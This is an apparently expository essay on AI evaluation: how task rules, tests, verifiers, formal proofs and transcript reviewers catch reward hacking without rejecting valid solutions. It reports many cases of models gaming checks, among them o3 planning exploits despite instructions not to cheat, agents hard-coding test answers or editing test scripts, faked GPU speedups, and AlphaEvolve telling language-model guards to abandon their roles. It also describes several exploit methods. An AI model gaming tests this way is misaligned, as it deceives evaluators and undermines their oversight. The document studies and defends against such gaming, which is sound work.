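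CAISI recommends that prompts state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". It now puts rules in clearly labelled blocks, separate from hints. It has also replaced some rules with technical restrictions. Models now do coding tasks entirely offline, and in cybersecurity tasks they can install packages and visit a list of approved websites. CAISI chose these restrictions after seeing how models had used the internet. Some had looked up answers, but others had read software documentation or used a public database of factored numbers to solve cryptography puzzles. A complete ban would have prevented those uses too.

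Under the new CVE-Bench rule, a model that broke in through a previously unknown vulnerability would fail, even though security researchers would find that far more interesting than the intended attack. *CVE-Bench v2.0* made a similar choice, with changes meant to stop agents from succeeding through shortcuts or through legitimate paths that the scoring did not capture. This is reasonable for measuring one specific skill, but anyone hoping for discoveries should record the use of an unknown vulnerability separately instead of just marking it as a failure.

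### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests are also part of the task statement, since they determine what passes. If they require something the written instructions leave out, they will reject valid solutions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of one of the most widely used coding benchmarks. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a problem's description and the code as it was before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they reported.

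The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems, or 82 of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a correct fix can still fail. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one of the three issues that the original programmer fixed together, but the tests cover all three.

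The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, since the other 362 problems may also have tests that reject valid solutions of kinds o3 doesn't usually write.

False rejections of this kind affect some models more than others. A model that saw the original fix during training may use the name that the tests require, while one that works out its own solution can be rejected for choosing a different name. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

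OpenAI had already tried to remove these faults, which should worry anyone following the fifth step. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Careful reading evidently misses a lot, perhaps because a requirement seems obvious to anyone who has seen the reference solution. The later audit found a better way to choose where to look, which was to examine the problems that a strong model kept failing. Before trusting a new task, evaluators could run a capable model on it many times and read the solutions marked as failures to see whether any of them work.

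OpenAI at first recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents then reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. A separate review by human engineers found 249. The engineers formed their own opinion of each task before seeing the automated analysis, which makes the agreement more convincing. Some of the faults cause correct solutions to be rejected, while others let incomplete solutions pass because the tests are too weak.

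*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post based on an independent audit of the whole benchmark, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. The estimate counts only tasks with ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests, so it is broadly consistent with OpenAI's higher figure.

### Naming methods or describing outcomes

A narrow rule, such as "use only the files provided", restricts which methods the model may use. Evaluators can usually enforce it by checking what the model did, but it may exclude valid methods that nobody thought of. A broad rule, such as "the solution must work on new data", describes an outcome. It leaves room for unusual methods, but somebody has to judge whether each solution complies.

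Narrow prohibitions also leave gaps, and Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) write in *BAITBENCH* that a list of them will never be complete. They also describe a small test with PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent has to improve a language model's score on a benchmark. The standard instructions prohibit specific exploits, including training on the test data and downloading a model that someone else has tuned. The researchers recorded an exploit in four of five runs after removing four such rules, and in none of four runs with the rules in place. The runs also differed in length and in which model the agent was improving, so this is only rough evidence that naming an exploit discourages it.

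A broad rule works well when people can easily tell whether it was followed, as the airline's policy shows. The wording that ended the loophole behaviour ruled out every way of getting a modification, including cancelling and rebooking, upgrading first, and methods nobody has found yet. It is also easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether the customer ended up on different flights. "Write good code" would be just as broad, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a program complied.

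Whether a narrow or broad rule is better therefore depends on how the evaluator will use the verdict. A training reward needs rules that a program can apply millions of times, which favours narrow ones, even though they will reject some valid methods. Someone assessing a possible discovery can ask an expert to interpret a broad rule, and loses more if a valid solution is rejected.

### Telling a model not to cheat

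Clear rules make a result easier to judge, but models don't necessarily follow them. In 2025, METR tested this on a task where o3 had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model without changing the resulting model much. An obvious exploit is to skip the training and copy the reference model. METR tried adding four different instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to exploit the task. Rogero reproduces the results:

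| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the intended methods | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

With only 20 runs, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is two runs. A result of 70 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 48 and 85 percent, so the instructions may have helped somewhat, but they did not solve the problem.

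Also, o3 was not always confused about the task. On another task, METR asked o3 whether its plan to exploit the scoring followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some tasks, though, it consistently answered that its exploits were what the user wanted, so clearer instructions might help there.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small replication in which o3 exploited the fine-tuning task in all ten runs. Explicitly telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model made no difference. When the researcher instead warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 exploited the task in three runs out of ten. That is a large drop even for such a small sample, but the result comes from one sentence tested on one task, and a model judge decided what counted as an exploit.

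Newer experiments give mixed results. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any solution that passes must be an exploit. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 exploited the tests 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt but only 1 percent with the strictest one. Both prompts told it not to modify the tests, but the strictest also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On larger software projects, a similar change to the prompt reduced the rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

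In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden solution file and a bug in simple puzzle games. Explicitly prohibiting hacks lowered the exploit rate for all five models, but never to zero. In Prasad and colleagues' main experiment, seven AI agents built models from data that contained a planted shortcut. A rule against relying on such shortcuts lowered the average exploit rate from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, which accounted for most of the average drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points.

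The rule in that experiment was still useful for judging the results. In one task, many rows of data came from the same source, such as a user or a device, and an agent could look up a source's known values instead of predicting new ones. That would be sensible if the same sources kept coming back. The basic instructions did not say that the final test would use only new sources, so a lookup was arguably an off-target solution under those instructions, but it was clearly an exploit when the rule was in place. The 54.0 percent is therefore easier to interpret than the 60.2 percent.

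A model's own explanation can't replace such a rule. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, and suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood what was allowed.

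Evaluators can also let models flag a badly stated task for a human and stop working on it, which shows the evaluators which tasks need rewriting. When Zhong and colleagues gave models this option, GPT-5's exploit rate on the larger software projects fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent, though the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell slightly, presumably because models sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

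## Building checks that block exploits and accept every valid solution

Written rules do not reliably prevent exploits, so evaluators also need automatic checks that catch them. The hard part is catching exploits without rejecting valid solutions. A low exploit rate means little unless evaluators also measure how many valid solutions still pass. Checks range from a few extra tests, which sample a program's behaviour, to formal proofs, which cover every case.

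### Held-out tests

A *held-out test* is a test that the AI system never sees while it works. A program that just contains the answers to the visible tests should fail it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well held-out tests work on 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each problem, an AI agent got a folder with the problem, most of the tests and the script that runs them, and it could edit any of these files. The researchers held back 30 percent of the tests, up to ten per problem. They tried three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

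On the 145 problems whose tests matched the instructions, eight submissions passed every visible test without solving the problem. Two hard-coded the answers to particular tests. The other six, all from Claude Code, used heuristics, which give the right answer for many inputs but not all. One such heuristic is to solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones, which works well if 0 is usually correct. The hidden tests caught both hard-coded programs but only three of the six heuristics.

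The rest got through because the hidden tests were a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones. A program that gives the wrong answer for 5 percent of the inputs in the pool will still pass ten hidden tests about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). More tests of the same kind would reduce that figure, but they would not catch errors on inputs outside the pool. Gabor and colleagues suggest asking a strong model to write more thorough tests. If the number of possible inputs is small, an evaluator can run the program on all of them, as Hodjat's team did with its suspiciously short set of rules.

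Four honest programs also passed every visible test but failed exactly one hidden test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case. The tests correctly rejected these programs, which contained errors but were not exploits. Only nine submissions to the 145 problems passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, so an evaluator who treated this pattern as proof of cheating would have been wrong almost half the time.

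The researchers compared hidden tests with two other detectors. One flagged any agent that edited or deleted the testing files. Only Gemini did this. It deleted the testing script several times after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up, and changed the script once. Its program was correct every time, so the detector found some undesirable behaviour but no wrong solutions. The detector also missed every hard-coded answer, because an agent can write those into its own program without touching the tests.

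The other detector was a model judge that read the problem and the finished program. With GPT-5 as the judge, it raised one false alarm on the 145 problems, about a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter, and missed no exploit that the researchers know of. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added very little to the judge. These results are encouraging, but the dataset used to compare judges contained only 12 exploits among 308 submissions, and people reviewed only the submissions that some detector had flagged, plus a few others. Contest programs are also short, and the researchers note that model judges did substantially worse on larger software projects in ImpossibleBench.

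Hidden tests are still useful because they cost less than a model judge and persuasive text in a submission cannot change their results. They stop working if those results feed back into the search, because the system can then optimise for them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, therefore recommends checking the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment ends.

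The same guide lists several quick checks that deserve more caution. One is to reject programs that contain certain commands, such as those that access the operating system. Another is to run a program twice on the same input and require identical output, which would reject a valid randomised method unless its random seed is fixed. A third is to look at the running time, since a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer. But a program that uses an exact formula would also finish quickly, so a short running time is a reason to read the program rather than reject it automatically.

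### Unfair tests encourage exploits

The remaining nine problems in EvilGenie were ambiguous. Some had several correct answers, but the tests accepted only one of them. Others had a test that contradicted the instructions. Agents hard-coded answers far more often on these problems:

| Agent | Hard-coded answers on 145 ordinary problems | Hard-coded answers on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 4 |
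| Claude Code | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference is very large and easy to explain. In one problem, the answer the tests accepted was arbitrary, so it was essentially impossible to pass without hard-coding that answer or changing the tests.

The verdicts are also harder to judge here. In one case, the tests arbitrarily required different numbers of decimal places for different answers. The agent calculated each answer correctly and then looked up the required format. GPT-5 classified this as an exploit, but the researchers disagreed because the program did solve the problem. They also think an agent that "fixes" a faulty test so that it accepts all correct outputs could be doing something benign or even desirable.

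A test that rejects valid solutions can also cause exploits, because it removes the reward for honest work but not the reward for cheating. When a problem has several correct answers, a verifier can avoid this by checking the properties that an answer must have instead of comparing it with one stored answer. If the task is to find a shortest route, for example, the verifier can check that the route is connected and has the right length, so that any shortest route will pass.

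### Attacking a verifier to improve it

Many verifiers have gaps that better test cases would not close, because the submission can interfere with the testing itself. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three strong models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models saw only the task description, not the verifier, and succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. In one task, an agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models found three separate ways to fake the display, so blocking one would not have been enough.

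Benchmark maintainers usually fix such gaps by hand after somebody has exploited them. Zhong and colleagues automate this with three AI agents, which take turns:

1. A *hacker* tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts in each round.
2. A *fixer* reads the successful attempt and edits the verifier to block it. It can also decide that the attempt was a legitimate solution and change nothing.
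3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the system undoes the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or the rounds run out. Without the solver, the fixer could make the verifier so strict that it rejected valid solutions along with the exploits. The verifier would then appear to be fixed because the hacker kept failing.

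The researchers added two features that help the loop find more exploits. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which an agent taking the real test could not do. When several tasks share the same testing software, a fix for one task spreads to the others.

They tried this on two benchmarks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. KernelBench asks for fast programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), and its verifier checks a program's output and measures its speed. Terminal Bench contains varied tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and each task has its own tests. To measure the results, the researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out exploits that other people had published, to invent its own, and to solve the tasks honestly:

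| Verifier | Published exploits that worked | New exploits that worked | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| KernelBench, straight from the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench, after a further repair | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, original | 50% | 39% | 76% |
| Terminal Bench, after the loop | 39% | 17% | 65% |

The second row shows what can happen without a proper solver. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers used the reference solution instead of the solver agent. The fixer's patches blocked `load_inline`, a standard function for including custom GPU code, along with the exploits. The task's instructions show a solution that uses this function, but the reference solution never calls it and kept passing, so the loop did not detect the problem. The final verifier rejected every honest attempt. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified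 found much the same fault in tests written by people.

The loop had briefly corrected the mistake. In round 11, a fixer tested its patch on a small program that used `load_inline` and narrowed the patch when the program failed. Gemini's honest attempts then passed 94 percent of the time. Those of Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model from a different company, passed only 22 percent, probably because a second defence still broke programs that called a GPU mathematics library directly. Over the next two rounds, the loop undid the correction by copying the broader patch back from other tasks. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer the honest attempts that had failed, and it relaxed two defences. Honest attempts passed again, and all the exploits still failed. The fall from 62 to 0 percent is therefore a real improvement, but it needed a repair that the loop did not make on its own.

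There are other reasons for caution about the zero. It comes from 133 attempts at 15 published strategies, and Zhong and colleagues counted an exploit as successful only if the program appeared to run at least 12 times faster than the reference. They chose 12 instead of 10 to exclude a few programs that gained speed by calculating with less precision, an arguably legitimate method. But that threshold would also exclude any exploit that faked a smaller gain.

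A hacker's failure to find more exploits is also weak evidence that a verifier is safe. When the researchers removed both extra features, the loop classified the KernelBench verifier as robust after two rounds, yet 52 percent of the published exploits still worked. With both features, the finished verifier also held up against Claude Opus 4.7, whose exploits had worked 61 percent of the time on the original. A loop can only block the exploits its hacker finds, so evaluators should repeat the process when better models appear.

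Terminal Bench did have a real solver agent, but the hardened tests still accepted 11 percentage points fewer honest attempts, or about one in seven of those that had passed before. The solver attempts each patched task only once, so a pass shows that at least one honest solution is still accepted, not that all of them are. In one task, an agent must repair a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compares one of the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This blocked programs that faked a successful fit, but it also rejected honest ones that had added a standard correction term to the formula. Some of the lost attempts may have been off-target, or had passed only because the old tests were weak. A person could estimate how many by reading a sample of the rejected attempts.

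A low-effort improvement would be to keep a collection of valid solutions that differ as much as possible and run all of them after every patch. For KernelBench, the collection would have needed at least two solutions besides the reference, one that used `load_inline` and one that called the math library directly.

A better verifier is not enough for some tasks. One task in Terminal Bench requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as after an ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish the two.

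Other benchmarks need a different structure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system that searches benchmarks for exploits. It found 219 flaws and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a task. Many of the flaws arise because the benchmark tests a submission in an environment that the submission can change, or relies on a report that the submission can alter. On SWE-bench, for example, a file that the agent adds to the project can change the reported result of every test. When the researchers alternated attacks and patches on four benchmarks without such fundamental flaws, the share of tasks open to exploits fell from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent. Given the KernelBench result, it would also be useful to know how many honest solutions the patched benchmarks accept, which this figure does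 not measure.

### Numerical scores

In mathematics, the verifier often calculates a number, and exploits can come from the difference between the exact quantity and what the computer calculates. Georgiev and colleagues describe several cases from their work with AlphaEvolve, along with the repairs. The very first problem they tried concerns functions *f* and the ratio

R(f) = (minimum over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

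Mathematicians had shown that the largest possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so a function with a ratio above 0.37 would have raised the lower bound. The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. Such an estimate evaluates the function at a limited number of points, so it can be badly wrong if the function varies wildly between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited this and got impossibly high scores.

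The proven limit of 0.411 made these exploits easy to recognise. A false score of 0.38 would have been much more dangerous, because it would have looked like a modest discovery.

If the researchers tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The integrals then become finite sums that a computer can calculate almost exactly. The minimum also becomes easy to find, because ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx changes linearly with *t* between multiples of the step width, so the verifier only has to check those multiples and the ends of the range. This restriction excludes every smooth function, but it probably lowers the best possible score only slightly, because a step function with enough steps can usually come close to a smooth function's score. The same approach improved the known bounds on several related problems.

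For other problems, the team kept a fast verifier and added a more rigorous one. For one problem, it wrote a quick version using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds, and a slower one using exact fractions. For another, it checked the size of a polynomial at sample points on a circle during the search and at more points afterwards. Using two verifiers is sensible because a search needs a huge number of evaluations and can tolerate some errors, while the few results that somebody wants to publish can each be given a slow check.

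Rounding can also cause false rejections. The kissing number problem asks how many unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. To check a proposed arrangement, the verifier takes the distance *d* between the centres of each pair of outer spheres and adds a penalty of 2 − *d* if *d* is less than 2. A valid arrangement has a total penalty of exactly zero. But if the spheres fit tightly, rounding usually leaves a tiny penalty, so a verifier that required zero would reject valid arrangements. Allowing an arbitrary tolerance could make the verifier accept arrangements in which spheres overlap slightly.

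Georgiev and colleagues avoid both mistakes with a mathematical argument. When the penalty is small enough (below about 10⁻²⁰ was enough), they can prove that an exact arrangement exists close to the approximate one. This let them raise the best known number of spheres in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. In a different problem about spreading points evenly on a sphere, they accepted an error below 10⁻⁸ without such a proof and described the results only as high-precision candidates.

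A careful verifier may score a valid result slightly too low. One team used AlphaEvolve to search for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the team wrote a verifier that counts only the parts of the object that definitely stay inside the corridor. It guarantees a volume of at least 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's object, which the team estimates at 1.84. The guaranteed volume is still larger than the team's estimates for the previous candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

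The most instructive failure involved verifiers that contained language models. The team invented a puzzle with three guards and three doors, in which the player asks two questions and then opens a door to win up to $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its complicated questions. Simpler wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then started telling the guards to abandon their roles, and eventually won $110 every time. As with EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, the verifier scored a valid solution too low and gave an exploit a higher score.

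In another game, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden function by sending questions to a cheap language model that had access to it. AlphaEvolve learned to phrase questions so that the model's replies revealed the function. The team fixed this by allowing only "yes" or "no" as replies and treating anything else as "yes". The model still got many answers wrong.

One surprising score came from an error in the researchers' analysis rather than a faulty verifier. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true for polynomials whose roots sum to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, and the results suggested that more pairs worked than they had thought. When they examined the polynomials, they realised that their analysis had relied on extreme cases whose roots could not sum to zero. From the score alone, they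 could not have told whether the verifier or their theory was wrong.

### Verifiers for problems that nobody has solved

A verifier is harder to test when no valid solution exists yet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of open problems faces this difficulty. After an expansion in July 2026, it had 50 problems, each with a purpose-built program to check solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the benchmark includes a problem only if a computer can verify the solution, so that nobody has to read every AI-generated proof.

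Some problems suit such checks very well. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table with 668 rows whose entries are all 1 or −1. For any two different rows, multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding the results must give zero. A program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in whole numbers, without rounding. It should accept every valid solution and nothing else, no matter how somebody found the table. Epoch AI listed the problem as solved in August 2026.

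On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two other problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". One asked for a surface with many singularities, points where it is not smooth. The other asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that it can be undone by passing one strand through another once. A month before withdrawing the surface problem, Epoch AI had changed its instructions because the verifier could not yet handle one of the methods, Method C. In September, it withdrew a third problem because a counterexample might be too large for the verifier to check.

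As far as its changelog shows, Epoch AI anticipated these false rejections before anybody lost credit for a solution. The hacker-fixer loop would not have helped much, because the solver needs a task it can solve. But evaluators could test such a verifier on easier versions of the problem that mathematicians have already solved, using solutions from as many different methods as possible. They could also have an expert read every rejected submission that comes with a serious argument.

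Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list further weaknesses of this approach. Some of the verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object for a program to check. And if the object a problem asks for does not exist, no submission can pass. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of its open problems are unsolvable for reasons like this, so a model's failure on any one problem is hard to interpret. These criticisms of Epoch AI's earlier benchmark carry some extra weight because Adamczewski works there.

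### Formal proof

Adamczewski and Bloom instead require a formal proof. Their benchmark contains 68 conjectures from Paul Erdős's problems, all open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A relatively small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to follow a proof to know that it is correct, even if it is thousands of lines long and very strange.

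But a dishonest submission could still prove a slightly different theorem, assume what it is supposed to prove, or interfere with the checking. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool that guards against this. The evaluator writes a file with the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the submitter returns a file with the same theorem and a proof. If Comparator accepts the proof, it guarantees that:

- the proof is of exactly the statement in the evaluator's file, including every definition the statement depends on;
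- it uses only the axioms that the evaluator has allowed;
- the kernel accepts it.

These guarantees hold only if the evaluator's file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the isolated environment for running the submission works, and the kernel is correct. To reduce the risk from a kernel bug, an evaluator can also run a second, separately written kernel, so that only one of the two has to be correct. Lean also publishes a comparison of proof checkers that ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject.

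Formal proof suits unconventional solutions unusually well because the checker does not compare them with a reference solution. There is some direct evidence for this. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, resolved two of the 68 conjectures under the benchmark's normal limits, and five in all counting extra attempts with larger budgets and other settings. It disproved one conjecture six times and proved another four times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments and the four proofs also contain three. Comparator accepted all ten proofs and disproofs.

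The false rejections happen earlier, when somebody translates an argument into Lean. An AI system may find a correct proof and fail to formalise it, often because the proof relies on standard results that Lean's mathematical library does not yet contain. The system then has to prove those results too, which may take more work than the new argument. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians often consider a very good answer. An evaluator looking for discoveries should therefore treat a missing formal proof as an unfinished check, not as a sign that the result is wrong.

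Comparator also cannot check whether the evaluator's statement matches what the evaluator meant. In a discussion among Lean users about how such a tool should work, Rute (2025) points out that it is useful only if the reference statement is correct. He recommends that somebody write the statement independently of the solution, test it extensively and ideally inspect it by hand. For Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, software translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed each translation. Most of the others came from a public library of formal conjectures.

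The risk is greatest when the submitter has to fill in part of the statement. Suppose an evaluator asks whether a conjecture is true, leaves a blank for the answer, and requires a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. The evaluator expects "true" or "false", but the submitter can enter the conjecture itself and then prove only that it is equivalent to itself. The proof is trivial but valid, so the kernel accepts it. According to Lean's documentation, every solution of this kind therefore needs an additional check, possibly by a person.

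Sometimes the evaluator can remove the blank. One benchmark problem asks for the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom turned the question into three conjectures, one for each number, and an AI system must prove or disprove each one as written. The submitter no longer supplies any part of the statement, so a person only has to check three short statements once, before anybody submits a proof.

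## Examining how a result was produced

A verifier checks what an AI system submits, but not how the system produced it. CAISI's *Background* mentions an example from SWE-bench Verified, where users discovered that AI agents had searched a project's version history for information about its future state. An agent that finds the original fix this way can submit the same code as an agent that worked it out. Both submissions will pass every test, including held-out ones, so a reviewer can tell which agent solved the problem only by reading the transcripts.

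Evaluators need to look at the whole run. *BenchShield* (2026) reports exploits in 314 of 456 transcripts, and the agents did legitimate work before they turned to an exploit, so inspecting the starting files or the final answer would not have been enough. The ordinary records also almost never showed whether an attempted exploit had affected the score. Without that information, an evaluator could reject a valid result, because an agent can try an exploit, fail, and then solve the task properly. The attempt may still worry the evaluator even when the result is valid.

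### How CAISI reviews transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, and reading a random sample works badly when cheating is rare. Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of CAISI's logs for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. At that rate, someone reading 100 random transcripts would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no such case (0.997¹⁰⁰).

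CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how language models score each transcript against a rubric of known ways to cheat on the benchmark. CAISI made the first reviewer models deliberately "overzealous" by giving them very simple criteria, such as flagging every internet search, because people could discard false alarms later but might never learn about a case that no reviewer had flagged. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the rubric. The models had to give the number of the suspicious message so that a person could find it quickly, and CAISI stored the human verdicts to test later versions of the system.

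Several models review each transcript independently. During development, CAISI used transcripts on which the models disagreed to find unclear rules. The finished system combines the models' scores, which gives a graded level of confidence and reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes. Combining scores helps less with mistakes that the models share. If three reviewers are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they all have the same misconception about what a task allows, the majority will be wrong as often as any one of them.

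The reviewers did best when CAISI gave them concrete examples of what to flag and what not to flag. Examples of what not to flag help keep reviewers from flagging honest work that looks suspicious, but they only cover kinds of work that somebody has seen before, so they won't include a solution that nobody expected.

Finally, a person confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Human confirmation removes false alarms but can't recover cases the reviewers missed, which is one reason the published rates are lower bounds. CAISI describes a sensible working practice, but it has not published how often its reviewers flag honest runs or miss cheating, so its account doesn't show how well the practice tells the two apart.

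CAISI also suggests a fully automatic version for benchmarks where models often break the rules, in which a model judge marks violations as failures. This saves a lot of work but removes the person who would notice a false alarm. A programmer describes such a false alarm in *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a report on his own attempt at a METR challenge to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Claude reviewed each submission for exploits. He added `num_stages=2`, a standard setting that helps to hide the delay in fetching data from memory. The program passed its correctness tests and Claude judged it legitimate in its written review, but the system still reported reward hacking and kept the program off the leaderboard. The program was no faster with the setting, processing about 423,000 elements per second compared with about 430,000 for his baseline.

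This is one person's account of one submission, and it doesn't establish what went wrong. But an evaluator could easily catch this kind of mistake by checking whether each verdict agrees with its stated reason and sending any contradiction to a person.

### What the reference solution does to original work

CAISI's reviewers had particular trouble with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Puzzle authors hide flags in many different ways, so a normal solution can look like a shortcut to a reviewer who doesn't know where the flag was supposed to be. CAISI reports that the reviewers became significantly more reliable when it gave them the benchmark's own solution files and write-ups.

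But CAISI had also used the reference solution to make reviewers overzealous. It described the expected solution and asked them to flag any successful solution that differed from it. This was reasonable for a first pass, since a person would read whatever the reviewers flagged. Treating the flags as final verdicts would mean rejecting every valid solution that was unconventional.

A reviewer can use a reference solution to understand the task or as the standard that other solutions have to match. These uses are easy to confuse because the reviewer sees the same document in both cases. Evaluators might intend the first and get something closer to the second, because a model that can see one correct solution may treat any departure from it as suspicious, even if nobody asked it to.

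Overall false-alarm rates can hide this problem. The following numbers are invented. Suppose agents produce 1,000 honest solutions, of which 950 follow the reference and 50 take a different valid route:

| | Flagged among the 950 that follow the reference | Flagged among the 50 that differ | All false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer without the reference | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Reviewer with the reference | 19 | 20 | 39 |

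The reference cuts total false alarms by more than half, but the reviewer now flags 40 percent of the unconventional solutions instead of 10 percent. Someone who saw only the total would miss that increase. CAISI's experience fits this pattern, but it also fits a reviewer that improved on both conventional and unconventional solutions, since CAISI does not report the two groups separately.

Withholding the reference is not a good answer either, because reviewers then flag intended solutions that merely look odd. It would be better to let reviewers use the reference to understand the task, but require them to justify any flag by naming a rule the agent broke, an input on which the result fails, or required work the agent skipped. A difference from the reference would not be enough.

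Evaluators could also review each transcript twice, once with the reference and once without, and have a person read those where the verdict changes. Transcripts that become suspicious only when the reviewer sees the reference are likely to include original work, but also some exploits that look like normal solutions until the reviewer knows what the task was for. The change should therefore not decide the verdict by itself. Where several valid solutions exist, the reviewer should see all of them, because one example reveals little about the rest, as the failed KernelBench patches show.

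### The GSO detector

GSO is a benchmark for making real software projects faster. To pass, a model's patch must preserve correct behaviour and achieve at least 95 percent of a human expert's speed-up. An exploit detector then gives GPT-5 the tests, both patches and a short rubric on what separates an improvement from an exploit. GPT-5 judges the patch several times, and the detector takes the majority verdict. Repeated verdicts from one model reduce random variation, but they can't correct any consistent bias towards the expert's approach.

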